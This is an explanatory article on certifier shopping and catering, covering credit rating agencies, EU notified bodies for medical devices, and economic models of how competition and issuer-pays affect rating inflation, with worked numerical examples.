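# Certifier shopping: competition among credit rating agencies, notified bodies and AI auditors

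## How issuers and manufacturers choose and pay their certifiers

Certifier shopping means seeking opinions from several certifiers, or switching between them, and using the most favourable opinion. A certifier here is a body outside a firm whose approval, grade or opinion other people rely on. Credit rating agencies grade bonds, notified bodies assess medical devices before they go on sale in the European Union, and auditors give opinions on company accounts.

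Most people who rely on a certifier's opinion don't pay for it. A pension fund relies on a bond's rating and a surgeon on a hip implant's certificate, but the bond's issuer and the implant's manufacturer choose and pay the certifier. Some certifiers may be stricter than others, meaning more likely to refuse or downgrade the same case. Clients then have a reason to prefer the lenient ones, and the strict ones risk losing work.

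### Credit ratings and the move to issuer-pays

A credit rating is a letter grade that expresses an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. John Moody began publishing such grades in 1909, with AAA as the highest, and sold them to investors in printed manuals. The business stayed small for a long time. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), an archival history of how US regulators came to depend on the agencies, cites a 1974 study that put Moody's entire workforce at no more than four people between 1920 and 1935.

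Around 1970 the rating agencies switched from charging subscribers to charging issuers. Under this model, called issuer-pays, the borrower whose debt an agency grades pays for the grade. A short history from the Mercatus Center, a US research institute, dates the switch to the early 1970s, while the archival history dates it to a series of steps between 1968 and 1970. A common explanation is that photocopiers let one subscriber cheaply copy the manual for others, which made selling manuals a poor way to pay for analysis. The new income paid for far more analysts. By 1995 Standard & Poor's (S&P) employed 800 and Moody's 560, according to the economic historian Richard Sylla, who thinks critics of issuer-pays overlook how much useful work those analysts did.

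In its staff report on the agencies, the SEC (2025), the US securities regulator, describes the conflict of interest as a risk that an agency sets ratings higher than the facts warrant to keep issuers as clients. The report also describes conflicts in the older model, in which investors pay through subscriptions. An agency may know that an important subscriber would profit from an upgrade or a downgrade, or that subscribers who buy new bonds would earn more interest if ratings were lower. Returning to investor-pays would therefore replace one set of pressures with another, though subscribers at least do not all want the same rating.

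### How regulation made ratings valuable

Issuers would pay something for ratings even without regulation, since investors lend more cheaply when they know more. US regulation added a second reason. In 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, told banks to invest only in securities that "recognized rating manuals" listed as investment grade, the upper part of the scale. From then on, an investment-grade rating helped an issuer sell to banks even if the banks didn't find it informative.

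On most accounts, the decisive extension came in 1975 and applied to broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients and for themselves. The SEC required these firms to hold minimum capital against their debts, and in counting that capital they had to mark down their securities by a "haircut". With a 5 per cent haircut, a bond worth $100 counts as $95. The 1975 rule tied the haircut on some securities to the grades of at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". The SEC published no criteria for recognition, and it didn't name the agencies it had in mind until March 1976, when it listed Moody's, S&P and Fitch in a letter to Lehman Brothers.

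SEC staff had doubts about this at the time. According to *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis*, the SEC's draft of late 1972 did not mention rating agencies. The idea came from the public consultation, in which 13 of 151 letters mentioned the agencies and nine of those recommended that the rule require their ratings. Some SEC officials preferred to value securities at market prices. They had just investigated the collapse of the Penn Central railway, whose short-term debt had kept a "prime" rating until three weeks before the bankruptcy, even though people at the rating firm knew of the trouble. The final rule required two ratings, up from one in an earlier draft, possibly to guard against inflated ones, but the SEC gave no reason. Issuers were already paying the agencies when the SEC wrote their ratings into law.

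Scholars disagree about how much the 1975 rule explains. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argues that it gave the agencies a "regulatory license" to sell, which clients must buy even if the ratings carry little information. White (2010), in *Markets*, likewise holds that regulation pushed three agencies to the centre of the bond market, so their mistakes were bound to have serious consequences. Sylla treats the rule as a minor detail. The licence theory does explain why demand for ratings survived Penn Central and then New York City's fiscal crisis, which is hard to explain by reputation alone. New York's bonds, too, had kept high grades until shortly before the trouble.

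Recognition also limited the choice of agency. The SEC recognised only four more firms over the next 25 years, and mergers had brought the number back to three by the end of 2000, according to the Mercatus Center. In 2006 Congress made the SEC publish its criteria. The list had grown to ten agencies by the end of 2024, and a 2026 SEC notice gives the number as eleven. The three largest still held 94 per cent of outstanding ratings at the end of 2023, down from 98.8 per cent in 2007. That share overstates their dominance elsewhere, because three-quarters of all ratings are on government debt, where they have almost no rivals. Issuers of US mortgage-backed securities have a real choice. Of the securities issued in the first half of 2024, two smaller agencies, DBRS and KBRA, each rated over 40 per cent by value, while S&P and Moody's each rated under 15 per cent. (The shares add up to more than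 100 per cent because most deals carry several ratings.)

The regulatory value of ratings is now clearest in insurance. US insurers must hold capital against their investments, and the better the rating, the less they need. *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), a note from SFA, the securitisation industry's trade body, reports that roughly 80 per cent of insurers' fixed-income securities go through a procedure that automatically converts an agency's rating into a regulatory designation, with no separate review by the insurance regulators' own valuation office. An insurer that wants to hold less capital therefore gains from a generous rating, as the issuer does, rather than simply being misled by it. The SEC accordingly says that users of ratings, as well as issuers, may engage in rating shopping.

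US law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of credit ratings or the methods behind them. The SEC can examine whether an agency follows its own method, but it cannot object that the method is lenient. Its staff say explicitly that registration is not a seal of approval.

### Tranches and credit enhancement

Ratings matter most in structured finance, where a seller pools many loans and issues securities against the pool. The securities are divided into tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. A tranche's credit enhancement is the share of the pool that can be lost before that tranche loses money.

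Suppose a $100 million pool of loans is divided into three tranches. The junior tranche, $8 million, takes the first losses, and a middle tranche of $12 million takes the next. The remaining $80 million is the senior tranche, which one agency has agreed to rate AAA. The senior investors lose money only if losses exceed $20 million, so their credit enhancement is 20 per cent. Now suppose another agency would grant the AAA at 19 per cent.

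| Tranche | Size at 20% enhancement | Losses it bears | Size at 19% enhancement | Losses it bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior (AAA) | $80m | beyond $20m | $81m | beyond $19m |
| Middle | $12m | from $8m to $20m | $11m | from $8m to $19m |
| Junior | $8m | the first $8m | $8m | the first $8m |

The loans are the same, but $1 million of debt has moved from the middle tranche into the AAA tranche. If AAA investors accept 5 per cent interest and middle investors want 7, the seller saves $20,000 a year, or $200,000 a year on a pool of $1 billion. Senior investors bear the cost if the loans do badly. Losses of $19.5 million would leave the senior tranche in the first deal untouched but take $500,000 from the one in the second, even though both were rated AAA.

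Real deals have other sources of protection besides junior tranches. O'Reilly's *Credit Enhancement for Mortgage ABS Deals*, a textbook treatment, lists surplus interest from the loans, a pool larger than the debt issued against it, and derivatives. It also explains that the structure depends on the quality of the loans and on how much enhancement the agencies require for the ratings the seller wants. When a manufacturing company issues an ordinary bond, its factories and debts are largely fixed, and the agency rates the company as it is. The seller of a structured deal starts with the desired rating and designs the deal to meet it. A small difference in strictness between two agencies therefore directly affects how much AAA debt the seller can issue.

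Two kinds of structured security appear repeatedly in the evidence. Commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) pass on the payments from a pool of mortgages on offices, shops, hotels and similar property. Collateralised loan obligations (CLOs) do the same with a pool of loans to companies.

### The CE mark and notified bodies

The European Union regulates medical devices under a different legal design, but here too the company being assessed pays its certifier. Before selling a device, a manufacturer must put a CE mark on it to declare that it meets the legal requirements. The procedure for establishing this is called a conformity assessment. EU law sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from sticking plasters up to heart valves and pacemakers. For most class I devices, the manufacturer makes the declaration alone. For higher classes, it must use a notified body, an organisation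 that an EU member state has designated to carry out these assessments. Many notified bodies are private companies, and they charge the manufacturer for the work.

In the United States, by contrast, a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration, itself assesses whether a company may market a device, as Cohen (2012) explained in *Notified bodies*, an investigation for the medical journal *BMJ*. A US manufacturer that dislikes the agency's decision has no second agency to try there, though in Europe it may have dozens of bodies to choose from. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a plan to simplify the device rules, counted 51 bodies designated under the main device regulation and 19 under the separate regulation for diagnostic tests.

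A manufacturer can sell a medical device throughout the EU with a certificate from any notified body. A German manufacturer, for example, can have an implant certified in another member state. The member state that designates a body also supervises it, but patients across the EU bear the consequences if that supervision is weak. The same rules apply throughout the EU, but the Commission's evaluation found that notified bodies apply them differently, which it linked to uneven designation and oversight. These differences give manufacturers a reason to choose one body over another.

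Manufacturers can also shop around only when notified bodies have spare capacity. When the present regulations took effect, in 2021 for devices and 2022 for diagnostic tests, very few bodies had been designated and manufacturers faced a bottleneck. A manufacturer that struggles to find any notified body is poorly placed to make several compete for its business. Unlike ratings, device certificates have no grades. A manufacturer needs only one approval, so it has no reason to do what a bond issuer can do, which is to publish two good ratings and withhold a third. Manufacturers instead shop by choosing a body for its reputation at the start, or by moving to another when the first asks for too much evidence.

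Financial audit follows a third arrangement, in which a committee of a listed company's board typically selects the audit firm and agrees its fee. In many countries, shareholders then vote on the appointment. The company pays the fee and can keep or replace the firm at the end of a term.

### Shopping and catering

People often use "shopping" for two different problems that can arise when clients choose their certifiers. In the narrow sense, shopping means that the client selects among opinions that certifiers have formed honestly, while catering means that a certifier loosens its judgement to win or keep the client.

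An issuer's choice among ratings can produce a biased result even when every agency is honest. Suppose that the AAA tranche of the pool of loans described earlier truly needs 20 per cent enhancement, and that each agency honestly estimates either 18 or 22 per cent, with equal probability and independently of the others. One agency alone is right on average. An issuer that asks two agencies and uses the lower figure gets 18 in three cases out of four and 22 in the fourth, an average of 19. With three agencies the average falls to 18.5. An investor who takes the published rating at face value therefore has too little protection on average. The effect disappears if the agencies always agree.

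Issuers can shop for ratings because agencies give them a preliminary rating, an indication of the likely grade, before they decide which agency to hire. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp quote a 2008 press account in which banks paid an agency only if it delivered the desired rating, and otherwise adjusted the deal or tried a competitor. The issuer can then publish only the favourable opinions, a practice known as selective disclosure.

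Catering begins when the agency that arrived at 22 sees the client leaving and announces 18. The agency need not be bribed or, perhaps, consciously dishonest, since a complex security leaves room for several defensible answers. Catering makes commercial sense only if the client can, or might, go elsewhere. A certifier may also be lenient because it sincerely believes in a lenient method. It will still attract many clients, and outsiders will find it hard to distinguish from one that caters.

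This distinction can be tested. If issuers only selected among honest opinions, tranches rated AAA by two agencies should be safer than tranches rated AAA by one. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found the reverse for collateralised debt obligations, structured securities whose pools hold bonds, loans or pieces of other securitisations. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. Agencies also adjusted their ratings upwards, beyond what their models gave, when the competitor's assumptions were more lenient. These findings are evidence that shopping is not the only explanation, though it may still be part of it.

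Shopping and biased opinions call for different remedies. A rule that made issuers publish every opinion they obtained would expose shopping but do little about an agency that had already biased its opinion. Strict internal controls at the agency would address that bias, but would do little to stop issuers from shopping. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that either problem can bias ratings without the other, so fixing only one is unlikely to be enough.

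People disagree about how letting firms choose and pay their own certifiers affects standards. The most pessimistic view is that it lowers them, because firms choose lenient certifiers and strict ones must relax their standards or lose business. Defenders of competition argue that more certifiers raise standards, because a newcomer can expose an established certifier's errors and a certifier with a bad reputation can lose clients to rivals. Others think the number of certifiers matters less than the rules on who appoints them, who pays them and which of their opinions the client must disclose.

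## The case that choosing one's own certifier lowers standards

Most of the reasoning behind the pessimistic view comes from two economic models. The first is about shopping among honest agencies, and the second adds catering. Both are about bonds, though little in the first depends on that.

### How honest ratings become biased

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, built the first model. In it, an issuer wants to sell a security whose value investors don't know. Two agencies can each estimate that value, with a random error that averages zero and has a typical size, or standard deviation, of s. Skreta and Veldkamp call a security more complex when s is larger, meaning that competent analysts are likely to disagree more about its value.

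The issuer first decides whether to ask one agency for a preliminary rating. After seeing the result, it decides whether to ask the other agency as well. It then chooses which ratings to publish, paying a further fee for each, and auctions the security to investors, who bid based on the published ratings.

Suppose for now that the issuer always asks both agencies and publishes only the higher rating. The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average of two honest ratings is unbiased, so the published rating is too high by half the expected gap. If the agencies' errors are independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation s, the expected gap is 2s/√π, or about 1.13s, and the bias is about 0.56s.

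*Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) sets out the integral needed for more than two ratings. On average, the best of three ratings is too high by about 0.85s and the best of four by 1.03s. A table from the University of Washington gives 1.16s for the best of five and 1.54s for the best of ten.

In structured finance, the bias lowers credit enhancement. The AAA tranche in the earlier example truly needs 20 per cent. If its issuer always uses the most lenient opinion it can find, the average enhancement behind the published AAA is as follows, with s in percentage points.

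| Opinions obtained | s = 0.5 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Two | 19.7% | 18.9% | 17.7% |
| Three | 19.6% | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| Four | 19.5% | 17.9% | 15.9% |

Even four opinions shift the enhancement on a simple security by only half a percentage point, but three opinions on a complex one let the seller of a $100 million pool issue about $3.4 million more AAA debt than it should. Shopping can matter even when a market has few certifiers, because the first alternative agency adds more bias than any later one. Going from one opinion to two adds 0.56s, more than going from four to ten.

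Similar arithmetic applies to pass-or-fail certificates. Suppose each notified body, judging honestly and independently, has a 10 per cent chance of approving a particular unsafe implant. A manufacturer that can try three bodies in turn has a 27 per cent chance of getting its certificate, provided the later bodies give no weight to the earlier refusals.

### Complexity and the number of agencies

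Issuers in the model don't always hide the lower of two ratings. Hiding it makes the security look more valuable, but publishing it makes investors surer of what they are buying, and because they dislike risk, they pay more for that certainty. Whether the issuer hides the lower rating depends on how far apart the two ratings are.

When a security is very simple, the agencies nearly agree. The issuer may publish only one rating to save the second fee, but this hardly misleads anyone. At moderate complexity, the issuer may do better by publishing both. As complexity rises further, the ratings differ more and the issuer gains by publishing only the better one. More issuers also seek a second rating, because it is more likely to differ from the first. Both changes increase the bias.

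The effect has a limit, because very noisy ratings give investors so little information that issuers stop paying for them. In Skreta and Veldkamp's numerical example, the bias grows with complexity until the ratings' typical error is nearly three times as large as investors' original uncertainty about the security, and then it collapses.

The paper uses this to explain why shopping became a serious problem only in the 2000s, although issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. It suggests that the mix of securities changed. Annual volumes of collateralised debt obligations in structured finance rose from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. In the model, issuers also have a motive to contribute to this change. An issuer that must publish every rating prefers a simple security, since uncertainty lowers the price. But an issuer that can choose among ratings may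 prefer a complex security, because the ratings will be more spread out and the best of them higher.

Adding agencies increases the bias or, if issuers don't use the extra agencies, leaves it unchanged. Issuers may not use them when each preliminary rating costs money, but competition may also lower that price, and issuers would then collect more ratings. Nothing in the model offsets this, because its agencies are already honest and competition cannot make them more so. People who think competition improves certifiers' work will object that the model leaves out that improvement.

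### Buyers who can subtract the bias

The model's most vulnerable assumption is that investors take each published rating as an ordinary honest estimate and ignore that the issuer selected it. Investors who knew s, and knew that the issuer had seen two ratings, would subtract 0.56s from the published rating to correct for the bias and bid accordingly.

Sophisticated investors might also make it impossible for issuers to hide ratings. If investors assume the worst about any rating they don't see, an issuer whose hidden rating is slightly better than the worst gains by publishing it. Investors can then infer that the ratings still hidden are even worse, which gives the next issuer a reason to publish, until no ratings are hidden. Skreta and Veldkamp concede in a footnote that they would expect this to happen with sophisticated investors.

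Shopping could leave such investors better informed than a single agency would. If they subtract 0.56s from the higher of two ratings, the result has a typical error of about 0.83s, compared with s for a single rating. Averaging both ratings would reduce the error further, to 0.71s. In the model, shopping harms investors only when they misread the rating.

Subtracting the right amount is difficult in practice, however. An investor who sees one rating may not know whether the issuer asked one agency or four, and s is hard to estimate for a new kind of security. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that even rational investors could have missed the change in the 2000s, because most of their evidence came from simple securities, on which ratings had been close to unbiased. This explains only a temporary mistake, and Skreta and Veldkamp accept in their CEPR column that the problem has corrected itself if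 investors now discount ratings. Whether investors do so is an empirical question.

Shopping biases ratings less when agencies use the same data and similar methods, because their errors will be correlated and the issuer will have less variation to choose from. With two agencies, the bias falls from 0.56s when their errors are independent to 0.28s when the correlation is 0.75. Ratings could still be disastrous if all the agencies made the same mistake, but shopping would not be the cause.

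### When inflating a rating pays

In an appendix, Skreta and Veldkamp sketch a version of their model with catering, in which an agency weighs a better chance of being hired against damage to its reputation. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro 2010, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) develops this trade-off much further.

In the model, an investment is good or bad with equal probability. A good investment never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability p. The agency's analysis is right with probability e, which is between 1/2 and 1. The agency posts a fee, F, does its analysis and shows the issuer a report. The issuer pays only if it wants the report published. No issuer wants to publish a bad report, so the agency earns nothing from one.

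The reputation cost, L, is the value of all the future profits an agency loses if investors catch it lying. They can catch it only when an investment defaults. The model assumes they then learn for certain whether the agency had called the investment good contrary to its own analysis, so an agency that made an honest mistake keeps its reputation.

Now suppose the analysis shows that an investment is bad. An honest agency gives up the fee and keeps its future profits, L. An agency that reports "good" collects F but risks exposure. The investment really is bad with probability e and, if so, defaults with probability p, so the expected loss is e × p × L. Inflating pays when

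F > e × p × L.

How high the fee can go depends on the investors. A share of them, α, are trusting, meaning that they take ratings at face value. The rest are sophisticated and understand the agency's incentives. A good rating persuades a trusting investor to buy two units, at a price V₁ for each. Without a rating, any investor will buy only one unit, at a price V₀. If the agency calls everything good, sophisticated investors learn nothing from the rating and refuse to pay the higher total. The issuer then sells two units to each trusting investor and earns 2αV₁, whereas without a rating it would sell one unit to everybody and earn V₀. It will pay up to the difference for the rating. A monopoly agency therefore inflates when

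2αV₁ − V₀ > e × p × L.

To illustrate the rule with invented figures, let V₀ be $12 million and V₁ be $10 million, each being the revenue from selling one unit to every investor. (V₁ is lower because investors need a better deal before they will buy a second unit.) Let e be 0.9, p be 0.2 and L be $15 million, so the expected loss from inflating is $2.7 million. If 70 per cent of investors are trusting, an inflated rating is worth $2 million to the issuer, which is less than the expected loss, so the agency does better by being honest. At 80 per cent the rating is worth $4 million, and the agency inflates. Below 60 per cent an inflated rating is worth nothing, since the issuer would earn more by selling an unrated security to everyone. In this model too, ratings are inflated only when many investors take them at face value.

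Better analysis doesn't reliably keep rating agencies honest. It makes an agency more likely to be exposed when it lies, but it also makes a good rating more valuable to the investors who believe it.

### Why two agencies can do worse than one

In this model, a monopoly agency has a larger immediate gain from lying than an agency with a rival. When there are two agencies, the issuer buys good ratings from both, and each agency can charge only for what a second good rating adds to the security's price, which the model assumes is less than what the first adds. But each agency in a duopoly probably also has less future profit to lose, so the net effect of competition on honesty is unclear.

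A second agency does harm mainly because it lets the issuer shop for a rating. Take 1,000 investments, half of them good, and two honest agencies that are each right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. If only one agency exists, it gives a good rating to 450 good investments and 50 bad ones. If both exist and the issuer needs a good rating from only one of them, 495 good investments and 95 bad ones qualify.

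So the second agency has let through 90 more investments, half of them bad. By assumption, a second unit of an investment with an even chance of being bad isn't worth buying. Trusting investors see one good rating and buy two units anyway. The issuer sets its price for them, which drives away sophisticated investors who would sensibly have bought one unit. When both agencies report "good", investors have better information, but they would have bought the same two units after a single good rating. Bolton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest duopoly always produces less total benefit than an honest monopoly.

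This supports monopoly only in some cases. Two honest agencies do better than one that inflates its ratings, so competition would help if it made agencies honest. In the basic model, it can do so only when there are relatively few trusting investors and a second rating adds little. If agencies would inflate ratings whether there were one or two of them, a monopoly is as bad as a duopoly, and investors and issuers together would be better off with no agencies.

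The basic model also treats the reputation cost as given. A two-period extension instead sets it equal to the second-period profits an agency would lose if exposed. When a rival enters, the current gain from lying and the future loss shrink together, so a monopoly and a duopoly inflate ratings under exactly the same conditions. This removes the possible advantage of competition, but two periods are a weak basis for a conclusion about reputation, which agencies build over decades.

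*Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) models agencies that compete indefinitely. Issuers cannot shop for ratings, because each can approach only one agency. Investors gradually revise their belief about whether an agency is honest, and an agency with a better reputation attracts more business. Competition therefore encourages honesty in agencies that want to gain or keep the lead. But it also divides the market, so each agency has less future income to lose if it is caught inflating ratings. In the numerical solutions, the loss of future income usually has the stronger effect, and agencies on average inflate ratings more in a duopoly than in a monopoly. Competition disciplines agencies most when their reputations are close and least when one agency dominates.

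The pessimistic conclusion depends both on shopping and on rival certifiers dividing a market of fixed size, which makes a good reputation less valuable to each of them.

### Booms and weak punishment

The inflation rule suggests that ratings should be least reliable in booms. Few investments default then, so an agency that lies is less likely to be exposed. In the example above, halving p from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the expected loss from $2.7 million to $1.35 million. If prices stay the same, the agency now inflates even when only 70 per cent of investors are trusting. Investors may also check less carefully when little seems to go wrong, which raises the trusting share.

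The risk of inflated ratings is especially high at the end of a boom, because future business then looks small compared with the fees on offer. In the two-period version, with e at 0.9 and p at 0.2, honesty is more profitable only if second-period profits count for more than 5.6 times as much as current ones. An agency has a similar reason to favour a client that brings it unusually large or repeated deals.

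Punishment is probably weaker in practice than the model assumes, so the model may understate the temptation to inflate ratings. Investors can rarely prove that an agency disbelieved its own rating, and they don't abandon an agency for good after catching it once. Agencies kept their business after Penn Central, for example. Other assumptions may overstate the problem, since the model's trusting investors never learn and its agencies can give only two grades.

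### Conditions under which shopping should pay

The models suggest that certifier shopping should pay most where five conditions hold.

- **Free choice.** The firm can approach several certifiers, or credibly threaten to leave the one it has. The certifiers must also differ in their judgements, whether through honest error or through strictness.
- **Payment by the assessed firm.** Honest ratings can become biased whoever pays, provided the issuer decides what to publish. The temptation to inflate, however, comes from a fee that depends on a favourable verdict, which is why some reformers want issuers to pay upfront.
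- **Hidden refusals.** Buyers, and other certifiers, don't learn about the unfavourable opinions. If they did, the firm would gain much less from trying again.
- **Quality that is hard to observe.** Certifiers then disagree more, and outsiders struggle to tell leniency from bad luck. Elamin, in *Believe Only What You See*, finds that an agency never reveals what it knows if nobody can verify its ratings. If outsiders can sometimes verify them, a sufficiently patient agency tells the truth.
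- **Users who need the certificate more than the information.** Like the insurers whose capital requirements depend on ratings, an investor whose rules allow only highly rated securities may know about the bias and have no wish to correct it. In a related model, Josephson and Shapiro (2015), in *Credit Ratings and Structured Finance*, find that agencies inflate more when investors with minimum quality requirements face stricter ones. A rule meant to keep such investors safe can therefore make the ratings they rely on less accurate.

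## The case for more competition, and what happened when certifiers entered

Defenders of competition argue that a rating lowers an issuer's borrowing costs only because investors believe it, so an agency that approves everything makes its own ratings worthless. Competition should give agencies more reason to stay credible, because issuers can leave an agency that investors no longer trust, whereas they may have to keep hiring a monopoly. Rivals also have a commercial reason to look for firms that the established agency has neglected or misjudged. Where certifiers are scarce, clients pay more and wait longer.

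### The US Credit Rating Agency Reform Act

The US Congress adopted this reasoning in the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006. *Certifier Competition and Product Quality* (Bizzotto, 2013) quotes the Act's finding that Moody's and S&P served "the vast majority of the market" and that "additional competition is in the public interest". The Act replaced the SEC's unpublished criteria and let a newcomer register once it had been in business for three years and could produce statements from ten large investors who used its ratings. It also gave the SEC 90 days to act on an application, but issuers continued to pay for their ratings.

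Some support for more competition came from people who used ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, quote the president of the US investment funds' trade body, who told a Senate committee that robust competition was the best way to keep ratings reliable. They also quote SEC commissioner Paul Atkins, who argued in 2008 that the SEC's own approach had unintentionally limited competition and the information that reached investors.

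High prices were another complaint about concentrated markets. In early 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425 per cent of most bond issues, with a minimum of $67,500. The fee for a $500 million bond could therefore reach $212,500.

The Act made entry easier, but the three largest agencies kept nearly all of their business, so it is a poor test of how competition affects standards.

### The shortage of notified bodies

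Scarcity has done clearer harm in medical devices. The EU's 2017 device regulations required much more clinical evidence from manufacturers and set stricter conditions for notified bodies, which had to obtain new designations. Partly because of the resulting bottleneck, EU lawmakers repeatedly extended the deadlines for existing devices, which now run to the end of 2027 or 2028 under the main regulation, depending on risk class. Many devices that notified bodies had approved under the older, weaker rules could therefore stay on sale for years longer than planned, so a shortage of certifiers can delay higher standards as well as new products.

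The European Commission also blames manufacturers for not being ready for the new rules. Its evaluation found that some innovative and niche devices had become harder to obtain, to the detriment of patients. It attributed the system's poor performance to limited capacity, fragmented oversight and uneven demands for evidence, so more notified bodies would address only part of the problem.

Capacity has grown since. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a regular survey of notified bodies, counted 52 designated under the main regulation at the end of February 2026. By then these bodies had received 31,902 applications and refused 989. They had issued about 18,000 certificates, up from about 1,070 by April 2022. The applications include withdrawn ones and 9,724 requests to change existing certificates,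 and one application can lead to several certificates, so subtracting certificates from applications does not give the number still waiting.

Waiting times are still long. Notified bodies issue certificates for a manufacturer's quality system, meaning how it designs and makes its devices. The riskiest devices also need a separate certificate for the product itself. The table shows the share of notified bodies that reported each typical time from signing a contract to issuing a new certificate.

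| Time from contract to certificate | Quality system only | Quality system and product |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 2% | 0% |
| 6 to 12 months | 30% | 8% |
| 13 to 18 months | 62% | 51% |
| 19 to 24 months | 2% | 31% |
| Over 24 months | 4% | 10% |

Manufacturers must first get a contract, which took less than two months in 65 per cent of cases but more than three months in 18 per cent.

The survey also suggests that a lack of notified bodies is no longer the main obstacle. The bodies recorded 524 reasons for refusing applications, and only 30 were a lack of resources. The two most common were that the device fell outside the body's designation and that the application was incomplete. Only 14 of the 52 bodies said that more than half of the submissions they receive are complete. A new notified body would receive the same incomplete files, though it might shorten the wait for manufacturers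 whose files are in order. Spare capacity would also make it easier for manufacturers to avoid a strict body, so adding bodies could lower standards even if it shortened the wait.

### When reputation keeps a certifier honest

The rating agencies have long defended themselves with the reputation argument. Thomas McGuire, a former Moody's executive, said in 1995 that preserving its track record was the firm's "bread and butter". Some evidence supports the argument. Becker and Milbourn cite a 2003 study by Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison, which found that reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002.

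But a reputation is worth only the future business it brings, so its value depends on where that business comes from. Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet studied this in *Rating the Raters* (2009). Their model has a single agency, which is either committed to honesty or opportunistic. Investors cannot tell which, and they revise their opinion of the agency as the products it has rated succeed or default. An opportunistic agency must choose between a gain now and future income, as in the model by Bolton and colleagues.

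In the model, an agency is tempted to inflate its ratings of complex products, and reputation keeps it honest only if enough of its income comes from other sources. If complex products are a major source of its income, there is always some chance that it will inflate their ratings, and once its reputation is good enough, it is certain to do so.

An invented example shows why. Suppose an agency earns $100 million a year from ordinary ratings and $20 million from honest ratings of complex products. Inflating the complex ratings for a year would earn it another $20 million, but with an 18 per cent chance of exposure, which would cost it three years of honest income. The expected loss is 18 per cent of $360 million, or about $65 million, so the agency does better by being honest. Now suppose a boom multiplies the complex business by ten. Inflating brings in an extra $200 million, while the expected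 loss is 18 per cent of $900 million, or $162 million. The agency now does better by inflating, even though it has two and a half times as much income to lose.

A good reputation can make the problem worse. Investors pay more for securities rated by an agency they trust, so the agency has more to gain from abusing that trust. They may also blame the first few defaults on bad luck. An agency can therefore build trust over years of honest ratings, then exploit it and lose it.

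Conditions at the agencies before 2008 look like the dangerous case. Moody's revenue grew almost fivefold between 1997 and 2007, from $457 million to $2,259 million, and Becker and Milbourn think the industry's profit growth was concentrated in structured products. The result from Mathis and his co-authors suggests that entry is risky if the newcomer takes the established agency's ordinary business, which helps keep that agency honest. They modelled only one agency, though, so their result isn't directly about entry.

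Bizzotto's model is more favourable to competition. An issuer can work to make its security safer, and an agency can demand a bribe for a good rating that the security doesn't deserve. With two agencies, investors see two independent ratings, and a low one makes a high one look suspicious. If the agencies care little about their future income, this comparison can make two agencies more informative than one, which gives the issuer more reason to improve the security. If agencies care a lot about their future income, a monopoly does better, because a monopolist bears the whole cost of investors losing trust in ratings, which duopolists would share.

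So competition may help most where reputation is least effective, as in Bizzotto's example of the rush of new asset-backed securities before the financial crisis. But the result holds only if investors are fully rational and treat a missing rating as a bad one. If issuers can profit from hiding a low rating, as in the shopping models, investors lose the comparison that makes the second agency useful.

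In practice, rival agencies also seem reluctant to expose each other's mistakes. Patterson (2014), in *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, an essay on antitrust law, notes that rating agencies have no history of pointing out flaws in competitors' ratings. If they did, investors who know little about rating methods might not be able to tell who was right. The issuers best able to criticise a security sell similar ones, so general doubt about that kind of security would hurt their own sales.

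Patterson also quotes a 2007 memorandum by Raymond McDaniel, then head of Moody's. McDaniel wrote that in some sectors the market "actually penalizes quality" by giving work to the agency that asks for the least credit enhancement. Moody's was a dominant agency, so he had an obvious interest in blaming competition, but he addressed the memorandum to himself and was describing how his own firm lost business.

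### Fitch and corporate bonds

The best-known study of entry uses the rise of Fitch, which began well before the 2006 Act. Fitch was much smaller than Moody's and S&P until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. It merged with another agency in 1997 and bought two more in 2000. Its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

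Fitch grew more in some industries than in others. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17 to 42 per cent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 per cent in air, water, truck and pipeline transport. Becker and Milbourn used this variation to test whether S&P's and Moody's ratings changed more in industries where Fitch grew more. They controlled for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in the same year.

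Ratings rose where Fitch's share grew. When its share was 14 percentage points higher, a typical variation in the data, firms' ratings were 0.19 of a notch higher on average. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A− to A, so this is equivalent to raising about one firm in five by one notch. Comparing the same firms over time and allowing for changes in their finances lowers the estimate to one firm in nine. For individual bonds, the estimate is about one in 17.

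The ratings also became less informative. They explained less of the difference in yields between bonds and predicted default less well. In one test, firms that S&P rated below investment grade were more likely to default within three years than firms it rated investment grade, by a factor of 7.7 where Fitch's share was low and 2.2 where it was high. This is more worrying than the rise in ratings, because investors could in principle correct for ratings that were all slightly too high, but not for ratings that distinguish less well between safe and risky firms.

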